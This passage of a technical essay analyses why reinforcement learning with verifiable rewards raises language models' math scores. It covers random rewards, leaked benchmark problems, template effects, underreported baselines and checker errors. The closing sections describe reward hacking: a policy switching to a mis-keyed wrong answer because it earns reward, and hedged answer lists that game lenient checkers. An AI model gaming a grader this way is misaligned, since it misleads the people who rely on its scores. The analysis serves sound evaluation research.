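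The formulas support only part of that conclusion. They explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why their accuracy would drift upwards. The average damage, n(G − n)/G, equals the credit an accurate verifier would have given, n(1 − n/G). A coin flip therefore cancels all of that credit on average, however strong the model is. A strong model loses less only because an accurate verifier would have given it less credit. The formula is also symmetric, so a model that gets 2 of 16 right suffers the same damage as one that gets 14 right.

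In the experiments behind the proposal, Chen and colleagues applied random rewards to R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from R1. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, but around step 150 the gradients exploded and performance collapsed. With clipping, the model also improved, by about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B had. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, although Shao and colleagues had seen it improve slowly.

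So the effect isn't confined to Qwen. Chen and colleagues also argue that contamination, meaning test problems in a model's earlier training data, doesn't explain it, because a possibly contaminated Qwen model didn't gain and a distilled Llama model did. But they report that this Llama's base model and teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so its gain doesn't show that the effect occurs in uncontaminated models.

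*Mirage or Method?* also identifies the model's existing ability, measured by pass@k on the target task before any reinforcement learning, as a key factor in whether results such as gains from spurious rewards appear. If a model already solves a problem some of the time, training can make its correct solutions more frequent.

### Newer models and synthetic problems

The most informative follow-up so far is *Probe with Participation Trophies*, by Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026). They used synthetic arithmetic problems, so recall of leaked answers is unlikely to explain any gains. To keep size and architecture fixed, they trained checkpoints of a single model, OLMo-2-7B, saved at different points in its development.

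Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of pretraining, the model solved 2.5 percent of the problems. From there, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average and random rewards only 4.3. The developers followed pretraining with mid-training, which continues training on a curated mixture of high-quality and task-focused data. After just 5 billion tokens of mid-training, the model solved 13.5 percent of the problems before any rewards, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

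That average gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0 and 77.5 percent. The effect also did not last. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three of them. Random rewards can greatly improve a model other than Qwen, but they do so unreliably, and results from a single lucky seed would be misleading.

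Mao and colleagues then tested whether the quality of the sampled answers explains the difference between checkpoints, as Chen and colleagues would expect. They collected rollouts from the end-of-pretraining checkpoint and the early mid-training checkpoint, attached random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on each collection, so both learned from the same responses and rewards. The mid-training checkpoint gained 4.5 points on the pretraining checkpoint's rollouts and 13.7 on its own, while the pretraining checkpoint gained 0.6 and 2.9 on the same two collections. One of the mid-training checkpoint's runs on the pretraining checkpoint's rollouts reached 80 percent. The gains therefore depend on something about the learner itself, beyond how many correct answers happen to earn a reward.

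Random rewards can raise accuracy even without real training problems. For a later mid-training checkpoint, Mao and colleagues replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and give the answer in a set format. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. When the prompt consisted of random tokens alone, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. A policy can't learn arithmetic from meaningless questions and random rewards, but training on the instruction can apparently make it better at using what it already knows. Mao and colleagues allow that the change may be superficial, such as a more reliable way of producing answers.

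*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) used a random number between 0 and 1 as the reward instead of a coin flip. It reproduced the effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but reported no such improvement for the OLMo 3 base model. Mao and colleagues, however, saw large gains on their arithmetic problems at some late mid-training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. The two studies used different tasks and checkpoints, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

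Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, attribute most of the gains on Qwen2.5-Math to recall of leaked problems, and found the same signs of contamination in the newer Qwen3-8B. They also found a small improvement on LiveMathBench, which they treat as free of leaks. Performance there improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, as one would expect if all three were bringing out the same existing ability.

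No single account explains all of these results. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, partly because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Recall may explain much of the gain on older benchmarks, but it can't easily explain gains on freshly generated arithmetic problems.

### What held-out accuracy reveals about the reward

The dispute over the mechanism has limited bearing on what can be inferred from rising accuracy. In the score equation, a fair coin is a verifier that rejects half of all correct answers and accepts half of all wrong ones, so it cannot tell them apart. Mao and colleagues prove that if the rewards are independent of the responses and no other training decision uses a verifier, then replacing the verifier with any other leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged. This holds even for a verifier that marks every correct answer wrong and every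 wrong answer correct. In that case, any mathematical ability in the trained model must have come from the original model and its inputs.

The policy did not exploit a verifier in these runs either, because the reward was random and nothing the policy wrote could make it more likely. The model solved more problems on MATH-500, but it did not learn how to solve them from the reward.

The run with incorrect labels is more troubling for a team that relies on held-out accuracy to catch a faulty verifier. Every reward in that run went to a wrong answer, yet accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 24.1 points, only 5 fewer than with true labels. A team watching accuracy rise would have had no reason to suspect that its answer key was wrong on every training problem.

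Correct rewards can still teach a model something. They did better than the alternatives on AIME 2025, and at the end of OLMo-2's pretraining they worked, while random rewards barely helped. But it is hard to tell from a single accuracy curve how much they contributed. On MATH-500, true labels beat coin flips by 7.7 points, but that difference doesn't measure what the model learned from the labels, because the two runs improved in different ways. With true labels, the model came to rely less on code as its reasoning in words improved, while with coin flips it mostly wrote more Python. A 20-point rise on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is consistent with either change.

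## Recall of leaked test problems

A policy may recall a test problem even if the team kept it out of RLVR, because the policy starts as a language model that has already trained on much of the web. MATH-500 and the older AMC and AIME problems have been online for years, often next to worked solutions. Wu and colleagues point to public code repositories that store benchmark problems with their official solutions.

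Recall easily explains a high score, but it's less obvious why it would make a score rise during training. Yan and colleagues ask why the base model's initial accuracy was limited if it already held the answers, and how training on incorrect rewards could help. They hypothesize that a model can store an answer without producing it when prompted, and that training makes stored answers easier to retrieve.

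### Training on other problems can revive a leak

To test this, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) leaked a benchmark on purpose in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*. They continued the pretraining of four small models, two Qwen2.5 and two Google Gemma 3, on 25 billion tokens of text. For one version of each model, they added five copies of the test set of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, to the first 2 billion tokens. The leak raised scores at first, but by the end of pretraining the contaminated models scored almost no higher than the clean ones.

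The researchers then trained both versions with GRPO on GSM8K's training problems, which included no test items. The contaminated models pulled ahead again, by 2 to 4 points. Those gaps are small for a test of 1,319 problems, where the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between two models near 60 percent accuracy is about 3.7 points, before counting variation between training runs. The evidence for an effect is that all four models showed the same pattern.

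After GRPO, the contaminated models also had an advantage, though a smaller one, on GSM-Plus, which the researchers hadn't leaked. They suggest that GRPO turned some of the leaked material into more general skill. But GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K problems, so having seen the originals may have helped there too.

Reinforcement learning can even improve recall of material unrelated to the training problems. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, trained models on 1,052 trivia questions and then asked for the email addresses of people who had worked at Enron, whose emails are public. They left out addresses that a model could guess from the person's name. The share of addresses that DeepSeek-V3.1 produced within ten attempts rose from 15.5 to 37.0 percent. In the run they plot for the smaller Qwen3-8B, the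 model never produced the addresses of 100 invented employees, so it had not simply become better at guessing. The figures come from the checkpoint with the best recall, so they somewhat overstate the gain, but recall improved in all three models they tried.

Both experiments show that a policy can get better at retrieving test answers without training on the test problems. Both rewarded correct answers, so they do not show that random rewards would be enough. Further training also does not always improve recall of leaked answers. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that fine-tuning contaminated models on MATH's training problems could raise or lower test performance, depending on how much of the test set had leaked. The models learned to handle new problems but also forgot some of what they had memorised.

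If a policy gets better at recalling leaked test problems during a training run, its held-out accuracy can rise even when the test grader is perfect. At the same time, the policy can be learning to exploit the verifier on its training problems.

### Completing half a problem

To look for leaks in Qwen2.5, Wu and colleagues cut benchmark problems short and had models continue the text. They counted how often the continuation matched the rest of the problem exactly, and how often it contained the right answer. Given the opening "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced word for word the rest of the 2^24 problem described earlier, then answered 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a question about divisors instead.

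The table gives the results when the models saw the first 60 percent of each problem.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: exact completions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: correct answers | Llama-3.1-8B: exact completions | Llama-3.1-8B: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 43.4% | 0% | 1.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
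| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.0% |

The completions are hard to explain without leakage. Given 60 percent of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored the rest exactly for 273 of the 500 MATH problems but for none from the two benchmarks that appeared after its release, so guessing can't account for much of its success on MATH. Guessing is more of a concern at 80 percent of the text, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, which it could not have seen, and Llama completed three.

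The answer rates are harder to interpret. Under the same settings, this Llama model solves only 1.6 percent of MATH-500 when it sees the complete problems, so its 2.4 percent on truncated ones is little evidence about leakage. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a better comparison because it solves 43.6 percent of the complete problems, and it still gets 15.0 percent of the truncated ones. LiveMathBench has a similar weakness as a control, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves only 7 percent of its complete problems.

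A model could also recall the missing part of a question and then solve it, without having memorized the answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves 72.2 percent of complete MATH-500 problems in this setting. At that rate, it would have solved about 39 percent of the truncated set by restoring problems exactly and working them out, but it solved 53.6 percent. Stored solutions could explain the difference, but so could nearly exact restorations or leaked problems that were easier than average. Wu and colleagues also found coherent reasoning and valid Python in the continuations, which they take as a sign that worked solutions had leaked along with the problems.

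The newer Qwen3 models show the same pattern. The base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters completed 21.8, 32.0 and 43.6 percent of MATH-500 problems, and none from LiveMathBench, when given 60 percent of the text. The post-trained Qwen3-8B completed only 5.8 percent of MATH-500, not far above Llama. Post-training may have only changed how the model continues a fragment, without removing the leaked problems from its memory, so a low completion rate from a chat model is weak evidence that its training data was clean.

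### Random rewards on fresh arithmetic

If random rewards work by bringing back leaked answers, they should stop working on problems that can't have leaked. To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote a generator called RandomCalculation. It starts from whole numbers between 0 and 100, and fractions, squares and cubes built from them, and joins these at random by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. It makes longer expressions by joining shorter ones in the same way. The team generated 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. One of the five-step problems is

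45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81²

with the reference answer 8586.00036544592.

A policy would almost never match such an answer exactly, so a reward of 1 or 0 would give it little to learn from. The team used a graded reward instead. If *a* is the policy's answer, *b* the reference answer and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero, the reward is

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

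For the problem above, an answer of 8586 gets a reward of 0.9998, 8600 gets just under 0.5, and 10,000 still gets 0.42. Because the reward measures closeness, a policy can get nearly half of the maximum with a rough estimate.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on the five-step and ten-step problems, using 700 of each set for training and 300 for validation. With correct rewards, performance improved steadily and eventually passed the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. With coin-flip rewards, training was unstable. It produced small, erratic gains on the five-step problems, which the team attributes to format learning, and these gains mostly disappeared on the ten-step problems. With inverted rewards, which are higher for worse answers, performance collapsed.

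The collapse is consistent with the large gain from incorrect labels on MATH-500, since matching those labels may take mostly sound working, whereas an inverted reward can be earned with any nonsense. Wu and colleagues also rewarded the most common wrong answer on RandomCalculation, which helped no more than random rewards did.

They conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination rather than Qwen's mathematical strength. They reason that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is good at arithmetic, so if strength were enough, random rewards should have helped here too.

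The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because RandomCalculation removes more than the leak. It replaces competition word problems with bare arithmetic, where habits that help on MATH-500 may be useless. The policy also trains on 700 expressions instead of a large and varied collection of competition problems. The correct reward is now graded while the random one is still a coin flip, so the rewards differ in how much information they carry as well as in accuracy. Any of these changes could have weakened the effect of random rewards.

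A cleaner test would keep the original training and score the policy on new competition problems. AIME 2025 comes close, but it is also harder than MATH-500, so the small gains from spurious rewards there may be due to its difficulty as well as the absence of leaks.

Wu and colleagues also take the model's token probabilities as a sign of recall. They sampled 100 problems from each task and measured how much probability the model gave to the number tokens in its answers. These probabilities were high on MATH-500 even before training, but spread out on ten-step arithmetic. Wu and colleagues argue that clipping under random rewards strengthens memorised answers, which are already likely, and does nothing for uncertain ones. But a number near the end of a solution can also be likely because the earlier working determines it. For example, a model that has listed the seven divisors of 24 above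 1 can write 7 without recalling the problem. The explanation also depends on clipping, and Chen and colleagues saw gains without it.

The other sign is that random-reward training changed responses on MATH-500 less than on the arithmetic sets. Word overlap between responses from before and after training was 0.60 (1 means identical) on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on the arithmetic sets. That fits recall, but the long decimals in the arithmetic sets leave more room for responses to differ. The scores are also averages over all problems, so they are weak evidence about the minority on which the policy went from wrong to right.

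### Looking for recall inside the model

Yan and colleagues tried to observe the retrieval directly. They first tracked perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, over 150 steps of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on incorrect rewards. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the correct answers fell, while that of the full text, including the prompt, rose. In Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, both perplexities rose. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's answer perplexity stayed high.

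They call this the "Perplexity Paradox" and take it as evidence that the policy was learning to go straight from a prompt to a memorised answer. But Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 was rising, and a policy that improves on a set of problems by any means will tend to have lower perplexity on the answers. On LiveMathBench, accuracy barely moved, so there was less reason to expect answer perplexity to fall. The rise in prompt perplexity isn't very surprising either, since GRPO updates the policy only on its responses and nothing keeps its predictions of prompts accurate.

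The repeat of the partial-prompt test is more persuasive. The policy also got better at completing the truncated text of MATH-500 problems that it had answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. It showed no such improvement on LiveMathBench. The rewards did not encourage the policy to reproduce test questions, so training seems to have made text it had already memorized easier to recall.

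To locate the retrieval, Yan and colleagues copied internal activations from the trained model into the original one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this reproduced. Copying activations from the MLPs, the part of each layer that researchers often treat as a store of facts, recovered more of the gain than copying those from the attention heads. Recovery stayed high up to layer 20 of 28 and dropped sharply at layer 21. A simple classifier also distinguished newly solved problems from ones the model had always solved best when it used activations from layer 20. The researchers conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval and that later layers adapt to the signal.

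Putting the original MLP weights back into layers 18 to 20 of the trained model lowered accuracy on newly solved MATH-500 problems from 98 to 86 percent, while accuracy on always-solved problems hardly changed. Restoring the weights in layers 21 and 22 instead lowered accuracy by only 6 points.

The two groups differ partly because of how they were defined. The original model could already solve the always-solved problems, so there was little reason to expect that restoring its weights would do harm there. Undoing part of a training run should also undo part of the gain, whether the gain came from recall, more Python or better mathematics. The evidence that the five layers are enough on their own is even weaker. When the team kept the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22, accuracy on the newly solved problems of MinervaMath, another benchmark, was 46 percent, below the original model's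 50 percent.

### Which problems count as leaked

Yan and colleagues treat every problem that went from wrong to right as leaked. This assumes part of what they set out to show, because better formatting, a switch to Python or luck on a second attempt can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. The same rule produced a "leakage" group on LiveMathBench, their control, even though they believe none of its problems had leaked.

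The rule also gave unstable groups. The original model scored 78 percent on the MATH-500 group when the team retested it, although the group was supposed to contain problems it got wrong. The researchers attribute this to contamination that the model could already use. A simpler explanation is that one failed attempt, under one set of conditions, does not reliably show whether a model can solve a problem. In a follow-up on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, restoring layers 18 to 20 had a much larger effect, cutting correct answers from 15 to 1 out of 38, but the trained model should by definition have solved all 38.

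Their choice of benchmarks has the same weakness. They chose MATH-500 and MinervaMath to study contamination because scores on these two changed most under spurious rewards. But Wu and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of MinervaMath's 272 problems when given the first 60 percent of its text.

In their final experiment, Yan and colleagues intervene more selectively. A classifier uses the model's layer 19 activity as it processes a prompt to estimate whether the prompt will lead to a leaked answer. If the score is higher than for 99 percent of control prompts, the program halves the activity of 50 neurons in that layer. If the model then no longer gives the right answer, the team infers that the answer depended on the memory shortcut.

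The classifier fired on 79 of the 128 newly solved MATH-500 problems, and the intervention removed 19 of the correct answers. It fired on none of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, the 100 LiveMathBench problems or 100 recent olympiad problems. It fired on three of 100 problems in another recent set, where accuracy fell from 36 to 35 percent.

Taken at face value, the test ties 19 of the 128 new successes, or 15 percent, to the suspected shortcut. The policy still solved the other 109, including 60 on which the intervention was active. Some of those may still be recalled answers, since halving the output of 50 neurons may not block every way of recalling an answer, and Yan and colleagues describe the shortcut as partly distributed over other layers. The count of 19 could also be too high, because the policy started at 100 percent on the tested group and any disturbance could only lower its score.

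The unchanged scores on fresh benchmarks don't settle that question, because the program almost never intervened there. The missing test would apply the same disturbance to correct answers on fresh problems. The team had earlier scaled neurons on leak-free problems without a gate and found no consistent effect. That result helps, but the experiment used a different number of neurons and did not isolate newly solved problems.

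The evidence that test problems leaked into Qwen3-8B's training data is much stronger than the evidence that it retrieves them through the same circuit as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Qwen3-8B completed truncated problems much as the older model did, and its accuracy rose substantially after training on incorrect rewards. But training improved its completions less, and the activation-copying experiment showed no middle-layer pattern, as with Llama and OLMo. The effect of each layer's MLP on the output also peaked at layer 33, compared with layers 21 and 22 in the older model.

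### Contamination, elicitation or strength

Gupta and Joshi list three competing explanations for the gains from random rewards: contamination, clipping that amplifies existing habits such as writing Python, and model strength. The first two overlap more than they appear to, because training that makes a policy retrieve leaked solutions more often also elicits something the model could already do. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the training elicits.

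Contamination explains why Qwen2.5-Math gained a lot on MATH-500 but little on newer tests, and why the partial-prompt completions improved. It can't explain gains on problems that never leaked, such as the fresh arithmetic of Mao and colleagues. They also found that random rewards helped later OLMo-2 checkpoints more on questions about invented facts. *Mirage or Method?* reports similar evidence from Qwen and Llama models on the Operation puzzles in KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark. Neither model could complete any truncated puzzle, even when given 80 percent of the text. Random rewards still raised Qwen2.5-7B from 27.2 to 53.6 percent and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 60.4 to 69.2 percent. Rewarding format alone added 10.0 points for Qwen, so some of its gain from random rewards may come from better formatting.

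The developers of the open OLMo models have nonetheless used random rewards as a test for leaks. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that training the base model with random rewards produced no benchmark gains, and takes this as evidence that the team had removed test problems from its data. This inference assumes that random rewards reliably bring out whatever a model has memorised, but Mao and colleagues found that the effect of random rewards varies widely between seeds and checkpoints. A flat result could therefore also come from an unresponsive checkpoint.

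Elicitation of general habits accounts for the 15 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained, without training, from a forced Python opening. It also fits a result in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, where the effect of random rewards depended on the training prompts. A narrow set of 100 mathematics prompts could improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, while a broad set of 10,000 chat prompts made its output more random and its performance worse, though the sets differed in size as well as breadth. This explanation leaves open why a generally useful habit would help so little on AIME 2025, and why a policy that was only changing its style would get better at completing test questions. The Python result is also ambiguous, because some of the recalled solutions contained Python, so a Python opening might itself prompt the model to retrieve them.

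*Mirage or Method?* favours model strength as the explanation. This explains the gains on leak-free puzzles and the failure of random rewards on many tasks that the models found hard. But random rewards still raised accuracy from 1.5 to 10.2 percent on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that the study classes as a weak area for Qwen2.5-7B. Strength also does not explain why two OLMo-2 checkpoints responded differently to identical rollouts and rewards. Even when the rewards are correct, current accuracy is a poor measure of how much a model can gain. Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints that both started at 3.5 percent on arithmetic, and the best run from each ended at 8.5 and 55 percent respectively.

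Random rewards can therefore work without leakage, but leakage probably contributed to the gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. None of these studies measures how much. A researcher could estimate this by splitting MATH-500 into the 273 problems that the starting model can complete from 60 percent of the text and the 227 that it can't, then comparing the gains from random rewards on problems of similar difficulty in each group. If the gains were about equal, recall would explain little of the 21.4-point rise.

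## Format, templates and answer extraction

Recall raises a score because the policy gives more right answers, but a score can also rise when the policy solves the same problems as before and the grader credits more of its solutions. This is common with base models, which have learned to continue text but not to answer questions in a fixed form.

In the earlier problem about 2^24, a policy that correctly counts seven divisors can still lose the mark. It may write "so there are seven values" without the box that the verifier looks for. It may box the 7 with a full stop after it, which some checkers reject. It may repeat a paragraph until it hits the token limit. The prompt may also wrap the question in a chat template, the fixed text that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. A model that never saw that template in training may not respond with a solution at all.

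In the score equation, a correct answer that the grader fails to extract or match raises FN. A response that runs out of tokens before reaching an answer lowers true accuracy instead, even if the model was close. An unfamiliar template can cause both problems. A more lenient grader recovers only the correct answers that were rejected, so reducing the number of unfinished solutions requires a better prompt or some training.

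### What a template costs

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured how much the prompt matters before any reinforcement learning. They gave two base models the MATH-500 problems in four ways. The R1 template describes a conversation in which an assistant puts its reasoning and answer inside separate tags. The Qwen template uses Qwen's chat markup and asks for a boxed answer.

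| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen template | 33.0% | 50.6% |
| Four worked examples, then the question | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| The question alone | 61.8% | 69.0% |

The larger model scored either 69 percent or 0 percent, depending only on the text around the question. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data included questions and answers run together, which would make a question without a template resemble the start of a training document. Dropping the template wouldn't help every model, since the Llama and DeepSeek models they tested were more likely to answer with one.

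Wu and colleagues likewise found that removing the chat template raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 50.6 to 72.2 percent and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B's from 40.0 to 67.6 percent. Scores for the instruction-tuned versions of both models, which had already learned the template, changed by less than two points.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B finished the random-reward run at 70.8 percent, about where it would have started without a template. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and concluded that the apparent gains largely reflect adaptation to the template and only bring the model up to its score without one. Training with true labels raised the score further, to 78.5 percent.

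Wu and colleagues also interpret this convergence as a sign of recall, but in their own results the template seems to suppress ordinary problem solving as well. Removing it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy, averaged over 16 samples per problem, from 48.8 to 68.5 percent on MATH-500, from 3.5 to 6.9 percent on AIME 2025 and from 5.8 to 9.5 percent on LiveMathBench. The last two benchmarks appeared after the model, and accuracy rose proportionally more on them, although those gains rest on few solved problems.

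Even a meaningless prompt can raise a model's math accuracy. Spurious Rewards, which reported the random-reward experiments, also tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the questions in a prompt of filler text from a LaTeX placeholder command. The model scored 19.4 points higher on MATH-500 than with Qwen's default prompt, nearly as large a gain as it had from random rewards. The filler contains no mathematics, so the model must already have been able to solve those problems.

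Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5B model from three of these starting points. Its average score on five benchmarks started at 7.9 percent with the R1 template, 24.2 percent with the Qwen template and 33.1 percent with the question alone. Given suitable training problems, all three versions ended at around 40 percent. A paper could therefore report a gain of about 32, 16 or 7 points, depending on the starting point, for much the same final performance. Liu and colleagues think the template destroys an ability that reinforcement learning then rebuilds.

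With the Qwen template, training on grade-school word problems gave the best final result, nearly doubling accuracy on the much harder test problems. Such easy problems are unlikely to have taught the model competition mathematics. With the R1 template, the choice of training problems mattered more, and accuracy leveled off at a lower level when the training set was narrow.

### Starting scores that were too low

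Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning for this problem. They compared the score each paper reports for its starting model with Qwen's official figures or with the standardised evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues. They found that the papers significantly underreported the starting scores, and that in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the properly evaluated starting model. The causes they suggest include wrong answer formats, poor parsing, unsuitable sampling temperatures, mismatched token limits and prompts without worked examples.

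The Spurious Rewards paper was one of the seven. Its starting score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 49.4 percent, while Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3. With the higher score as the baseline, the gain from coin-flip rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the format-reward run, which ended at 63.2 percent, shows no gain. True labels still add 14.2 points. The Spurious Rewards team accepts that sensitivity to prompts makes absolute scores harder to compare between papers, but reports that its results held across several prompts.

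In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. Its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems. But the same base model scored 61.8 percent for Liu and colleagues when they prompted it with only the question.

Wang and colleagues address the issue in an appendix headed "(Only) Format Correction?". They replaced the correctness reward with one for any answer the verifier could parse, right or wrong. On the 1,209 problems, this alone brought the model to 65.0 percent, and the share of its test responses that contained a box rose from 60 to 94 percent. Another run had no reward, only a term in the training objective that makes the output more varied. It reached 63.4 percent after 20 steps, and the researchers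 suspect that format explains this gain too.

Prompting with the bare question, rewarding parseable answers and encouraging variety each bring the model to between 61.8 and 65.0 percent. That leaves roughly 9 to 12 points of the 37.6-point gain for the correctness reward to explain. Better formatting is unlikely to explain the rest. In the one-problem runs, the correctness reward beat the format reward by 7.4 points even though the two policies boxed their answers about equally often. Format also mattered much less on AIME 2024, where the format reward added 1.6 points and the correctness reward, with training on the same 1,209 problems, added 10.4.

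Adding the missing boxes can't explain the whole format gain either. If only boxed answers could score, the starting model was right in 60 percent of its boxed responses (36 out of 60). At that rate, boxing 94 percent of responses would give a score of 56 percent, not 65 percent. The boxed answers must also have become more accurate, perhaps because the model learned to finish its solutions.

*Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a post on the technology blog Baobao Algorithm Notes, summarises the audit's other cases. One paper rewarded a model for confidence in its own output. Once the starting model could use the boxed format, it beat the trained model on GSM8K word problems. Intuitor, another method that rewarded self-certainty, never exceeded the starting model's official score with worked examples.

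However, the audit compares the starting model's score in one setup with the trained model's score in another. If the better setup would have raised the trained model's score equally, the reported gain would stand. Chandak and colleagues concede that it isn't fully fair to compare a trained model without worked examples to a starting model with them, but they argue that training which improves reasoning should at least beat changing the prompt alone.

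The experiments above mostly support them. After training for correctness on the larger set, Wang and colleagues' policy boxed every answer on MATH-500, so a better setup could not have recovered any missing boxes. Liu and colleagues' policies finished with similar scores whichever template they started with. A poor setup therefore lowers the starting model's score far more than the trained model's. Scoring both models in both setups would show how large the difference is, which is one reason to publish trained weights, as Chandak and colleagues request.

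### Correct answers that checkers reject

A complete, boxed answer can still be marked wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding from the Tülu 3 project that the choice of answer-extraction method alone can change MATH scores by up to 10 points.

After an answer is extracted, the checker has to recognise whether it is correct. Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 problems from each of four training sets and used GPT-4o, whose verdicts agreed closely with human ones, to decide which responses were correct. Rule-based checkers rejected an average of 14 percent of the correct answers from a strong 32-billion-parameter model, and 22 percent on the challenging Skywork-OR1 set. Rules struggle with equivalents that depend on context, such as 0.5π and 90°, or 3 hours and 180 minutes. The rejection rate was higher for stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers take less standard forms. FN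 can therefore rise again late in training, after the policy has mastered the basic format.

Many rejections have more trivial causes. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, and four checker configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewrites. For the default configuration of one widely used library, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0 percent of the failures, and a full stop at the end could be enough to cause a rejection. Another configuration of the same library disagreed with the default on 49.9 percent of the rewrites. These results show that different checkers can give the same set of answers very different scores, but they aren't error rates for real training runs, because policies don't produce such variants equally often.

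These rejections shape what the policy learns during training. Suppose four of eight rollouts reach the correct answer, 7, but only two of them box it. The two boxed answers get an advantage of +1.73. The other two correct solutions get −0.58, the same as the four wrong ones. The update reinforces boxing the answer but also discourages some sound reasoning.

This measurably lowers the trained policy's score. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi report, a policy trained with an ordinary rule-based checker scored 51.8 percent, while one trained with TinyV, which uses a small language model to recheck rejected answers, scored 54.5 percent.

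### Where format learning ends and exploitation begins

A policy can score higher without solving more problems. Learning the expected format lowers the grader's false-negative rate (FN), so more correct answers get credit, whereas exploiting the grader raises its false-positive rate (FP), so more wrong answers do. Suppose a policy solves half of a benchmark, and the grader rejects 20 percent of its correct answers and accepts none of its wrong ones. The policy scores 40 percent. Its score rises to 50 percent if it learns to write every correct answer in a form the grader accepts, or if it instead learns to get 20 percent of its wrong answers accepted.

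Strange behaviour doesn't reliably show which of these has happened. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English. If the answers are right, this switch only lowers FN, even though it looks like gaming.

The single problem that Wang and colleagues used for training is an example of the reverse. The correct answer, a wind speed, is the cube root of 2048, or about 12.70, but the dataset's reference answer is 12.8. Before training, 57.8 percent of the model's responses gave 12.7 and 6.3 percent gave 12.8. Training accuracy approached 100 percent within 100 steps, so the policy had evidently switched to 12.8. Such a response doesn't look suspicious, but the policy had learned to replace a correct answer with a wrong one because the wrong one earned the reward. By the definition used here, that is a small verifier exploit, made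 possible by an error in the answer key, and the MATH-500 score rose despite it.

Responses that list several candidates are harder to classify. Some lists are correct, such as the two solutions of x² = 9. A response may also box 6, correct a mistake and then box 7 as its final answer. If the checker reads only the first box, it wrongly rejects that response, and a policy that learns to box only its final answer is learning format. But "6 or 7" doesn't answer a question with one answer, because it doesn't commit to either number.

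Suppose a policy's best guess is right on 50 of 100 such problems and its second guess is right on another 15, and the checker accepts any list that contains the right answer. The policy scores 50 with one guess per problem and 65 with two. The number of false positives among those 65 depends on how a list is graded. If the first item counts as the answer, true accuracy stays at 50 percent and 15 of the 65 accepted responses (23 percent) are wrong. If a list of two guesses counts as no answer, true accuracy falls to zero and all 65 are wrong.

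Under both conventions, though, the policy solves no more problems than before, and the 15-point rise depends on false positives. Format learning and exploitation therefore remain distinct, but a team has to decide what counts as a final answer before it can measure how much a policy exploits the verifier. The second convention is better when the question asks for a single value, because a reader given "6 or 7" would still have to work out the answer.

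Attempts to reduce false negatives can create this problem. If a checker misses correct answers because of the surrounding text, a team may let it search the whole last line for a match. The checker then credits those answers, but it also accepts lines that hedge by listing several answers.

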